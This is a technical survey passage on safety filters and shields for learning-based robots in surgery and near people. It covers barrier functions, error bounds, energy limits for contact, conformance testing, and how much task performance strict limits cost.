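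A small position error is enough to defeat a filter. The barrier filter described earlier, with a gain of 2 per second, limits the approach speed in mm/s to twice the distance in millimetres. If the vessel is 1 mm closer than the filter estimates, the filter still allows an approach speed of 2 mm/s at the moment of contact.

| Estimated distance | Speed the filter permits | True distance | Speed it should permit |
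|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 4 mm | 8 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 4 mm/s | 1 mm | 2 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s | 0 mm | 0 mm/s |
| 0.5 mm | 1 mm/s | 0.5 mm inside | Retreat at 1 mm/s |

The error matters most where the filter is supposed to restrict motion most. The tip touches the wall at 2 mm/s and ends up almost 1 mm inside the vessel, although the filter has satisfied its condition at every step.

Delay has a similar effect. If the tip and the vessel approach each other at 10 mm/s, a distance measurement that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 1 mm. Motion can break the guarantee even when the measurements are perfect. If breathing pushes the vessel towards the tip at 3 mm/s and the filter treats the vessel as stationary, a tip that starts 3 mm away and moves at the permitted speed reaches the wall in about 0.55 seconds.

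If the engineer knows the largest possible error $e$, the filter can subtract it from the estimated distance $\hat h$:

$$u \le \alpha(\hat h - e).$$

With $e = 1$ mm, the tip stops when the estimate reaches 1 mm, so its true distance is between 0 and 2 mm. If the vessel can move at speeds up to $w$, the limit tightens further, to $u \le \alpha(\hat h - e) - w$.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) added such an allowance to the barrier condition for robots that estimate their state with a learned model. It related the model's worst error to how densely the training data cover the states. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

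The allowance has limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a related kind of barrier protects the original safe set when estimation errors are small, but only an enlarged set when they are larger. If the safe set ends at the vessel wall, the enlarged set includes part of the vessel. Stronger settings tolerate larger errors in theory, but very strong ones make the commands swing sharply when the estimate changes slightly, which would be undesirable near tissue.

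### SSP: a filter with a learned model

Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy (SSP), which Hu and colleagues released in March 2026, deals mainly with errors in the model of the robot's motion. It can filter any policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning.

The state $s$ is the position and orientation of the instrument's end, and the action $a$ is a velocity command. A small neural network learns the functions $f$ and $g$ in

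$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the network gets wrong. The network learns from 100 demonstrations of each task. Because it predicts a rate of change, which a solver adds up over time, it provides the derivative that a barrier condition needs.

Hu and colleagues then compare predictions with what the robot did. They record the largest error in the predicted rate of change, $E_{\dot s}$, and the largest error in the predicted next state, $E_s$. The filter uses both as worst cases. For a no-go region with barrier function $h$, it permits an action only if

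$$\min_{y}\Big[\nabla h(y)^{\top}\big(f(y)+g(y)\,a\big) - |\nabla h(y)|\,E_{\dot s} + \alpha h(y)\Big] \ge 0 ,$$

where $y$ ranges over every state within $E_s$ of the measured one.

For a tip that moves straight towards a vessel, suppose the gain is 2 per second, the speed error is at most 1 mm/s and the position error is at most 0.5 mm. The condition becomes

$$-u - 1 + 2(h - 0.5) \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad u \le 2h - 2 .$$

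At 5 mm, the tip may approach at 8 mm/s instead of 10. At 1 mm, it has to stop.

These error bounds are useless if the robot wanders into states that the network has never seen. SSP therefore has a second barrier, which keeps the robot near its training data:

$$h_{\mathcal D}(s) = d^2 - \|s - s_{\mathcal D}\|^2 ,$$

where $s_{\mathcal D}$ is the closest state in the demonstrations and $d$ is the largest permitted distance from it. At each step, a quadratic program finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies both barrier conditions.

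By the theorem, a robot that starts safe stays safe under this filter, given the learned model and its error bounds. The proof assumes that the second barrier keeps the true errors within $E_{\dot s}$ and $E_s$, so the worst-case expression in the filter is never larger than the true value of $\dot h + \alpha h$. Since the filter keeps the worst case at or above zero, the true value is too, and the robot stays out of the region by the usual barrier argument.

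### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Hu and colleagues tested SSP on four simulated surgical tasks, with a sphere or a cylinder as the no-go region. They filtered three kinds of policy: one trained by reinforcement learning with help from demonstrations, a diffusion policy that imitates demonstrations, and a controller that follows a fixed path. They ran each combination 20 times with each of three random seeds. The table shows the share of runs with a collision before and after they added the filter.

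| Task | Region | Reinforcement learning | Diffusion policy | Path follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | Cylinder | 50% → 0% | 58% → 12% | 92% → 17% |
| Retrieve gauze | Cylinder | 72% → 0% | 75% → 18% | 98% → 0% |
| Pick up a needle | Cylinder | 98% → 0% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 0% |
| Transfer a block | Cylinder | 57% → 0% | 100% → 10% | 68% → 8% |
| Reach a needle | Sphere | 70% → 0% | 82% → 7% | 92% → 0% |
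| Retrieve gauze | Sphere | 50% → 0% | 83% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| Pick up a needle | Sphere | 98% → 0% | 97% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| Transfer a block | Sphere | 58% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 47% → 0% |

With the filter on, the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions in 480 runs across eight settings. The filter was clearly the main reason, since the same policy collided in at least half of its runs without it.

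The other two columns are harder to reconcile with the theorem, which does not depend on the policy. If its conditions had held in every run, no filtered policy could have collided. Hu and colleagues do not identify which condition failed. The true error may have exceeded the bound, or the two barriers may have left no permitted action. The theorem also assumes continuous time, while a real controller holds each command for a short interval.

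The region's shape may also have contributed, because most of the remaining collisions involved cylinders. A cylinder's barrier function is a smoothed version of the larger of two distances, one to the curved side and one to the flat ends. One common smoothing formula overstates the larger distance near the rim, which would leave a thin strip just inside the rim unprotected. Hu and colleagues do not say which formula they used.

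The reported safety margin is the smallest value of the barrier function in a run, and averaging it over runs can hide collisions. The filtered path follower collided in 17% of runs, but its average margin was still positive because the good runs offset the bad ones. An average cost can hide failures in the same way.

Hu and colleagues then moved the reinforcement learning policy and the learned model to a da Vinci Research Kit without changing either. They placed a virtual sphere with a radius of 40 mm, or a cylinder with a radius of 34 mm, between the instrument and the object it had to pick up. The unfiltered policy entered the region in all of its ten trials, and the filtered policy entered it in none. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but ten trials are too few to show that the filtered policy's true entry rate is low.

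In a separate demonstration, a path follower made a cutting motion on an artificial lung. With the filter, it went around a spherical region that represented a critical structure, then returned to its path.

The no-go regions in these tests were fixed shapes at known coordinates, so the system did not have to find a vessel in an image or follow one that moved. The tests therefore provide substantial evidence about errors in the robot's motion but none about errors in the region's position. The barrier also applies only to the tip of the instrument, so the shaft could cross the region without violating the constraint. Hu and colleagues plan to detect no-go regions from camera images in future work.

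### What the largest observed error can bound

The first step of the proof is the weakest. Staying near the demonstrations makes the network more likely to be accurate, but the error there could still exceed the largest one observed so far. After 60 independent runs, the next run of the same kind has about a 1.6% chance of producing a larger error than any of them.

The filter changes where the robot goes, so the next run may also differ in kind from the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues' algorithm measures the error bounds before the filter is turned on. In 14 of the 16 settings with the two learned policies, the largest error in the predicted rate of change was higher with the filter than without it. For the reinforcement learning policy that reached for a needle near a cylinder, it rose from 0.0066 to 0.0263. For the diffusion policy that transferred a block near a sphere, it rose about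 elevenfold. A bound from unfiltered runs would have been too small in both cases.

Larger errors did not always lead to collisions. That diffusion policy never collided, and neither did several path followers with far larger errors. A filter with a wide margin can prevent collisions even when an assumption fails, but its safety then no longer follows from the theorem.

The second barrier is meant to prevent such surprises by keeping the robot close to familiar states. Its strength depends on $d$, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.5 without giving units. If positions are in metres, as in their path measurements, the robot could move half a metre from its nearest demonstration. Their straight test path was only 0.35 m long, so this barrier would hardly restrict the instrument's position.

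The model's state also describes only the instrument, so even a perfect error bound would not cover a vessel that moves when the instrument pulls on nearby tissue.

### Bounding where a person could be

A person near a robot arm is also hard to predict, but a shield only needs an upper limit on how far each part of the person's body could move before the robot stops.

Industrial robots use a simple form of this idea. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the protective distance in ISO/TS 15066. Let $v_h$ be the speed of the person towards the robot, $v_r$ the speed of the robot towards the person, $T_r$ the robot's reaction time, $a_s$ its braking and $C$ an allowance for sensor error. With constant braking, the distance is

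$$S_p = v_h\Big(T_r+\frac{v_r}{a_s}\Big) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_s} + C .$$

The first term is how far the person moves before the robot stops, and the next two are how far the robot moves. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 5 cm, the distance is 0.73 m if the person moves at 1.6 m/s and 0.25 m if the person stands still. A filter designed for a person who stays still would therefore leave about half a metre too little space if the person suddenly stepped forward.

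Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, criticise standard filters for assuming that people move at constant velocity. Their barrier function also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop, and they tested it on a real industrial arm. This should improve the prediction, but a person can still change direction after the measurement. An assumed maximum speed for the person covers any change of direction, as long as the person does not exceed it.

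In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) used such a limit to build what they describe as the first provably safe control of a robot arm near people using deep reinforcement learning. Their shield encloses each part of the human body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, which grows with time to cover everywhere that part could reach. It also encloses the moving robot in capsules. Like the fallback shields described earlier, it allows each short motion only if the robot could then brake to a stop, in this case without any robot capsule touching a human one.

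The policy chose a new target every 200 milliseconds, while the shield repeated its check every 4 milliseconds. A person moving at 2 m/s can travel 40 cm between policy decisions, but only 8 mm between checks.

Thumm and Althoff trained policies in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. With random targets, the policy without a shield hit the person in about 20% of episodes. When the person blocked the shortest path, this policy hit the person in almost every episode early in training and in about a quarter of episodes later. The shield prevented every dangerous collision in both tests, including during training.

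Under the shield's definition, contact is safe rather than dangerous if the person walks into the robot after it has stopped. This happened in about 10% of shielded episodes with random targets. The person's movements were prerecorded and could not change in response to the robot, which a real person would probably have noticed.

### Limiting the energy of a contact

A robot whose shield stops it before any contact cannot hand over an object or feed someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents SARA shield, which permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit that depends on the body part and the shape of the tool.

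The energy limit depends on whether the person can move away. For contact between a hand and a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules (J) if the hand is free but 0.02 J if the robot could trap it against a table. In one pose of the test robot, the moving mass at the point of contact was 4.26 kg, so the robot could move at up to about 0.42 m/s towards a free hand but only 0.10 m/s towards one it could trap.

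The shield treats a contact as trapping unless it can show that the body part cannot reach the table in time, that the gap between robot and table is wider than the body part, or that every relevant point on the robot is moving away from the table. It makes similar checks for hands caught between two parts of the robot's arm.

Thumm and colleagues argue that the simple rules in the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 do not guarantee safety for every robot. In one mode, the draft treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a 4.26 kg mass has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which is more than their limit of 0.11 J for the face and more than six times their limit for trapping a hand with an edge.

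Their own guarantee also has conditions. The tracking system's error and delay must have known limits, no body part may approach faster than 1.6 m/s, the arm must follow its planned path within a known error, and the model must include every surface that could trap someone. If a colleague leaves a trolley behind a worker and nobody adds it to the model, the shield could classify a trapping contact as a free one and permit more than four times the safe speed.

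The speed limit of 1.6 m/s comes from a 2010 machine-safety standard. Thumm and Althoff had cited the same standard for a limit of 2 m/s, which would raise the protective distance in the example above from 0.73 to 0.85 m. Someone who lunges to catch a falling part might move faster than either limit.

The energy calculation leaves out the person's own speed because Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. But a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 J, which exceeds the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with a hand. The person could therefore be hurt even if the robot met the guarantee.

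### What the hardware tests measured

Thumm and colleagues tested SARA shield on a real arm with a device that measures collision forces and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They measured each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They also let the robot hit a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of the pendulum's swing. The energy stayed below the shield's limit for every pendulum mass at all five limits, from 0.1 to 0.7 J.

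These are direct measurements of physical quantities, so they support the guarantee better than a simulation could, but they test only part of it. In the force tests, the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so tracking errors could not affect the result. The pendulum can also understate the robot's energy, because some energy may be lost in the impact or stay in the arm. At higher speeds, the measured energy was well below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that the impact may have been less elastic than they had assumed.

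Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, used a related shield on an arm that worked directly with people. The arm's policies were learned from demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning, but the shield does not depend on how a policy was trained. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The energy limit for feeding was 0.001 J, in case the fork hit an eye. The measured feeding trials used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

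Without the shield, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run included a violation. With the shield, there were no violations in 120 runs. The study counted a state as unsafe if the robot had too much energy at a moment when, according to the model, it could have touched the person, whether or not any contact or injury occurred. The shield uses the same model to decide when to brake, so the result shows that the shield works fast enough on real hardware to enforce its rule, but not that the person always stayed inside the predicted capsules.

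Engineers have started to apply these energy limits to deployed robots. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a calculated peak energy of 0.295 J for one such robot, which is below the limit for a blunt impact with a free hand but above SARA's limit for the face. The paper treats head contact as unlikely because the robot works less than 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker's head could be below that height when they bend down to pick something up.

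### How the assumptions compare

The guarantees promise different things, and each depends on different facts about the world.

| System | What it guarantees | Assumptions about the robot | Assumptions about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP | The end of the instrument stays outside a region | Model errors never exceed the largest ones observed | The region is in the right place and does not move |
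| Thumm and Althoff's shield | The robot has stopped before anyone can touch it | The arm follows its planned path exactly | Tracking error has a known limit and no human joint exceeds 2 m/s |
| SARA shield | The robot's energy at contact is below a limit | Path errors have a known limit | Body parts approach at up to 1.6 m/s, the model includes every surface that could trap someone, and people do not add to the impact |

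Shields that protect people rely on sounder assumptions than any current guarantee for soft tissue. A person's body has roughly known dimensions and is usually visible to cameras. In a factory, it is reasonable to treat a robot as safe once it has stopped.

None of this carries over easily to surgery. A blood vessel may lie beneath the surface the camera sees, and it can move into an instrument that has stopped. The robot also causes much of the motion. If the instrument grips tissue attached to the vessel, the vessel can move about as fast as the instrument, so a bound on the vessel's speed based on breathing alone would be too low.

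An engineer could still adapt the method. Suppose a vessel moves at up to 5 mm/s, the error in its measured position is at most 1 mm, and the measurement and the start of a retreat together take 0.2 seconds. The vessel could then be up to $1 + 5\times 0.2 = 2$ mm closer than the last measurement showed, before counting the tip's own motion. The calculation is easy, but someone has to establish those limits for each patient. The fallback also has to be a retreat through tissue known to be free.

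### Testing the assumptions

Supporters of formal methods can reply that every safety claim depends on assumptions, and that a conditional guarantee at least states them in a form that engineers can test, such as "the error is at most 1 mm." A policy trained with an average cost limit also depends on the patient resembling the simulator, but with no measurable threshold for how close the resemblance must be.

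Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, turn this into a procedure called reachset conformance. For each test run $m$, the engineer gives the model the same starting state and commands as the real robot and calculates the set $\mathcal R^{(m)}(t)$ of outputs that the model allows at time $t$. The model passes if the measured output $y_m(t)$ always lies inside:

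$$y_m(t)\in\mathcal R^{(m)}(t)\quad\text{for every run } m \text{ and every time } t .$$

Suppose the command is 10 mm/s for one second and the model allows a speed error of up to 0.5 mm/s. The instrument should move between 9.5 and 10.5 mm. If it moves 10.8 mm, the model has failed, and the engineer has to raise the error bound to at least 0.8 mm/s before relying on any proof that uses it. The method searches for the smallest error bounds that cover all the measurements, because needlessly large ones would make the robot too cautious.

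This test compares the robot with the model separately at each moment, which is enough for rules about no-go regions, such as "never enter the vessel." A rule about order, such as clamping a vessel before cutting it, needs a stricter test of whether the model can reproduce each whole run.

A model that covers past runs may still fail to cover the next one. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) addresses this by bounding the probability that its models will cover new behaviour. The bounds do not require the errors to follow any particular distribution. In tests on two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot, the models covered new behaviour more reliably than the methods they were compared with, using similar or smaller error sets.

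This would be a better foundation for SSP's theorem than the largest error in a set of runs, because the guarantee would come with a stated probability. But it would no longer be absolute, since a robot whose model covers 99% of new runs is proven safe only in those runs. The new runs must also come from the same conditions as the measured ones, so engineers should collect the measured runs with the filter on and, for surgery, in moving tissue.

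Testing can continue while the robot works. A monitor can compare each new measurement with the set the model predicted a moment earlier, and start the fallback or call a surgeon if the measurement falls outside that set. The warning may come too late for a fast event such as a patient's cough, but it would catch slower problems, like a region drifting out of place as the tissue shifts.

Guarantees are most likely to become untestable in the most complicated scenes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* reports that recent research has moved towards learned shields to handle more varied surroundings. If such a shield detects danger directly from images, it may have no stated speed or distance to compare with a measurement, in which case its safety again has to be estimated from test runs.

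## What strict limits cost in task performance

Every allowance for sensor error or sudden movement makes a safety guarantee more credible, but slows the robot or keeps it farther from its target. Critics conclude that strict limits make robots slow or even useless. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many researchers see safety filters this way, but argues that the loss is not inherent. It proves that a good enough filter reduces performance no more than the limit itself does.

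### Three sources of lost performance

Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the best expected reward without any limit, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ the best that a policy can earn while obeying the limit. Let $J_{\text{enf}}$ be the best possible under the limit as the robot enforces it, including every margin for error, and $J_\pi$ the reward of the trained policy. The total loss is then

$$J_{\text{free}}-J_\pi=\underbrace{(J_{\text{free}}-J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{the limit itself}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}}-J_{\text{enf}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{enf}}-J_\pi)}_{\text{training}} .$$

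Suppose the instrument's fast route earns 10 but enters the vessel, and a slow route earns 8 and passes 2 mm from it. If the engineer can locate the vessel only to within 3 mm, the filter blocks the slow route too, which leaves a wide detour worth 6. If training then produces a clumsy policy that earns 5 on the detour, the robot loses half the original reward. Protecting the vessel accounts for only 2 of the 5 lost points. Better imaging could recover 2 of the others, and better training the last one.

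### Why a perfect filter adds no further loss

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that leaves an action unchanged if it is certain to keep the robot in the viable set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that is.

A policy that already satisfies the limit outputs only safe actions, so the filter doesn't change its actions or its reward. Any other policy becomes safe once filtered. The robot can therefore behave in exactly the same ways with the filter as it can under safe policies, and the best possible reward is the same. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in the filtered problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward.

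In the equation above, a perfect filter makes the second term zero. The third term also becomes zero if the learning algorithm converges, which is hard to guarantee for neural networks. The first term does not change, so the instrument still has to take the slow route. The theorem also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which requires exact knowledge of the viable set.

The experiments gave a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. With one filter, which simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action, the car had no violations during training in any of five runs per task. Its final reward matched that of ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) on the first task and exceeded it on the second, where it also learned faster.

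Obeying the limits takes away little reward in these tasks, because the circle lies inside the wall and the direct path to the goal often misses the pillars. The SAC baseline also had an incentive to avoid violations, since each one ended the episode and cut off further reward. The results therefore show that a filter need not hinder learning, but they do not measure how much reward is lost when a limit blocks the best route.

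### A surgeon's hand and a learned policy on one tool

The evidence from surgical robotics looks worse for strict limits at first. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga studied a simulated tool that moves under the combined force of an operator and a learned policy. The tool should follow a straight line to a goal, but a rigid obstacle blocks the line, so the tool has to go around the obstacle and rejoin the line on the other side.

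The space around the obstacle has four zones. In the first, more than 15 mm from the surface, the policy earns reward for progress and for staying near the line. In the second, between 7.5 and 15 mm, it earns reward for moving along the surface at a distance of about 10 mm. The third, closer than 7.5 mm, is the danger zone, where it receives a penalty for being there and a larger one for touching the obstacle. The fourth covers the same distances as the second but applies once the tool has passed the obstacle and should return to the line.

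MADDPG and rMAPPO combine all these terms into one reward, and both can train several policies together. MADDPG learns from stored experience, while rMAPPO is a version of PPO with a memory. The third method uses the epigraph form, which searches for the best performance that a separate safety constraint allows. It replaces the danger penalties in the reward with a signed constraint, which is negative when the tool is at least 0.5 mm from the obstacle and positive otherwise.

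Training required a stand-in for the operator. In one version, this was a second policy that learned alongside the robot's. In the other, it was a fixed rule that pulled the tool towards a point moving along the line, like a damped spring. The table shows the share of time steps in which the tool was within 10 mm of the line when the obstacle was a sphere.

| Method | With a learned partner | With a fixed partner |
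|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 38% | 88% |
| rMAPPO | 61% | 69% |
| Epigraph | 3% | 80% |

No method touched the sphere. The epigraph method tracked the line poorly with a learned partner, but most of that shortfall came from training rather than from the constraint. With a fixed partner, the method obeyed the same constraint around the same sphere and stayed near the line 80% of the time. The fixed partner helped by pulling towards the line, but the result still shows that the constraint allows good tracking.

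A deliberate margin cannot explain the loss either, because the method aims for a constraint value of −0.05 when the policy is in use, which is only about 1.25 mm from the surface. All the policies observed their distance from the obstacle but not the direction to it, which may have encouraged wide detours.

Zhang and colleagues then took the policies trained with a learned partner and tested them on a new cube, placed 2 cm from the usual position.

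| Method | Progress towards the goal | Steps within 10 mm of the line | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| rMAPPO | 96% | 30% | 1.1% |
| Epigraph | 93% | 3% | 0% |

At 60 steps per second, spending 1.1% of a full run inside the obstacle amounts to about 0.2 seconds. The epigraph method made nearly as much progress without touching the cube, but took a much wider path. MADDPG also avoided contact, mostly by stopping in front of the cube. It had the highest tracking score of the three because a tool stopped on the line counts as following it.

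The hardest obstacle was a hollow, perforated cone whose walls cross the line twice. These policies had trained with the fixed partner. The epigraph method never collided but stayed near the line for only 36% of steps, compared with 80% for rMAPPO, which spent 1.8% of its steps in collision. Both finished just outside the 10 mm goal radius. The constraint may account for some of the difference, since rMAPPO took a path that it forbids. To measure how much, the study would have needed to compare the policies with the best collision-free path.

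### Sixty episodes with real operators

Two people then replaced the artificial partners, using a stylus to move the tool past the simulated sphere. Each person completed five episodes with each of six policies, so each policy's figures are averages over ten episodes.

| Method and training partner | Success | Steps needed | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, learned | 90% | 787 | 0% |
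| rMAPPO, learned | 70% | 899 | 0.4% |
| Epigraph, learned | 100% | 668 | 0% |
| MADDPG, fixed | 100% | 551 | 1.9% |
| rMAPPO, fixed | 100% | 625 | 2.1% |
| Epigraph, fixed | 100% | 543 | 0% |

The strictest method was no slower here. The epigraph policy trained with a fixed partner needed the fewest steps, although its lead over MADDPG was well within the variation between episodes.

Poor coordination probably explains much of the lost time. A policy can learn to work with an artificial partner that behaves unlike any person. The rMAPPO policy trained with a learned partner pushed against the operator almost constantly, and the opposing forces cancelled about 86% of the effort, compared with 18% for the epigraph policy trained with a fixed partner.

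The study is too small to rank the methods reliably. If two equally reliable policies failed three times in 20 episodes between them, chance would put all three failures on the same policy about one time in five. The simulations used only three or four training runs per method. The two operators had supplied the data used to calibrate the stylus, so they were not an independent test group. None of the obstacles deformed as tissue does. The study also left out safety filters, so it cannot show whether a filter would have added less time than the epigraph method.

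### Time lost to stopping near people

Researchers can directly measure the performance a robot loses when working near people by comparing a shielded robot with the same robot running freely. Thumm and colleagues (2024) recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated a robot arm moving between two points on the same table under different safety rules. The results table shows how much of its unrestricted path the arm completed with a sharp tool.

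| Rule | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy according to the type of contact | 92.5% |

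The first and third rules both aim to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. The third recovers 52 percentage points by tracking the person and calculating the stopping distance, so uncertainty caused that loss. Allowing low-energy contact recovers another 23 points, but this changes the limit itself. The last step keeps the energy limits and recovers 10 more points by working out which contacts could trap someone, so uncertainty caused that loss too.

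The two rules based on 0.25 m/s are not reliable comparisons, because a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed. On the real arm, with a person who could see it moving, the full shield completed 93.7% of the path and the last-moment stop completed 55.9%.

A ban on contact makes some tasks, such as handing over an object, impossible. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated training tasks, therefore includes a second mode that permits contact after slowing the robot to 5 mm/s.

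A mixture of rules also performed best in an earlier experiment, *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019). The robot arm ran at full speed until a person came close, then slowed down, and stopped only for the person's head.

Strict limits reduce performance less when people visit the robot only occasionally. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes an unfenced factory robot that solders motor cables while workers load parts every 12 to 15 minutes. Its developers recorded the production of ten motors and replayed the data under different safety rules. Stopping whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table added 23% to production time. A learned monitor that slowed the robot for intrusions into an outer zone and stopped it for intrusions into an inner one added 9%. Using stop zones that grew with the robot's speed added 11%. On a 159-second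 cycle, the learned monitor saves about 22 seconds per motor compared with the simple stop.

Part of that saving may come from weaker protection, because the monitor is an uncertified prototype. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when someone was near, which still left its energy above the limit for the face. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot would have to slow to about 43% of normal speed to meet that limit. Movements in the outer zone would then take about 63% longer than at 70% speed. Better sensing could not remove that extra time, because it would come from the limit itself.

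### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes a well-known failure in mobile robots, the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot stops because its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. Performance drops well before robots freeze. The paper cites a threefold loss at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and other work in which robots froze completely only at 0.55.

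Worst-case predictions explain much of the performance loss under strict limits. A person who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could reach any point in a circle of about 8 m² within one second. If people are scattered at random at 0.55 per square metre, these circles would leave only about 1% of the floor free.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that a robot can freeze even if it can predict everyone's path perfectly, because its planner doesn't account for people making room for it. A planner that assumes people will step aside can keep the robot moving, but safety then depends on their doing so.

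### Learning to avoid the filter

A robot can also recover time without changing its safety rule. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) used an arm that packed small items into four boxes beside a person. The arm slowed in steps as the person came closer. A neural network learned from about 90 minutes of operation to predict how much the arm would slow on the way to each box, and the arm chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

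This reduced the average time per item from 24.7 to 18.6 seconds, or 25%, compared with choosing boxes at random. When full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, the arm had fewer choices and the saving was 19%. Choosing the box farthest from the person barely helped, because the person had often moved by the time the arm arrived. All of the recovered time had been lost to poor choices under the rule, the third term of the equation. The method works best when people repeat their movements, as they do in structured factory work.

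Reinforcement learning policies can waste time by triggering their shields unnecessarily. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a robot arm to reach targets near a simulated person. The shield intervened in 2.5% of steps. They added an earlier check for whether a whole action, followed by a stop, could bring the arm into contact with the person. If it could, the system either tried random alternatives until one passed or moved the action's target to a nearby safe point. Interventions fell to about 0.25% of steps. Trying random alternatives did not reduce performance, while moving the target reduced it slightly.

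Attempts to teach the policy to avoid triggering the shield did less well. In a separate navigation task, a fixed penalty of 0.01 for each intervention had no effect, while one of 0.1 made the robot avoid the shield but do worse at its task. Near the person, a Lagrangian method that treated interventions as a cost never learned a useful policy, even after extensive tuning. Other policies succeeded at the same task with the same shield, so the optimisation was what failed.

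Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' penalty worked better on a quadrotor, perhaps because it grows with the size of each correction. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a policy with the same filter it will have when deployed, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

A filter can also push policies that imitate demonstrations into situations that no demonstration covered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, using models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motion. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, a barrier filter steered the real arm around it, but the models then often failed to finish the task.

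Their remedy was to vary the demonstrations without collecting more of them. Some followed curved paths or paths shifted to one side, even with no obstacle present. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the usual demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the varied ones, and $p_S$ the distribution that the filtered robot encounters. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ measure the difference between two distributions. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations is varied, then

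$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu,\ p_S\big)\le(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S).$$

Therefore, if the varied demonstrations are closer than the usual ones to what the robot will encounter, the mixture is closer too. Engineers cannot check this in advance, because $p_S$ depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles.

On the real arm, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% to as much as 90% once the robot's training covered the detour. The filter was the same before and after, so testing only the original models could have made it seem responsible for the failures.
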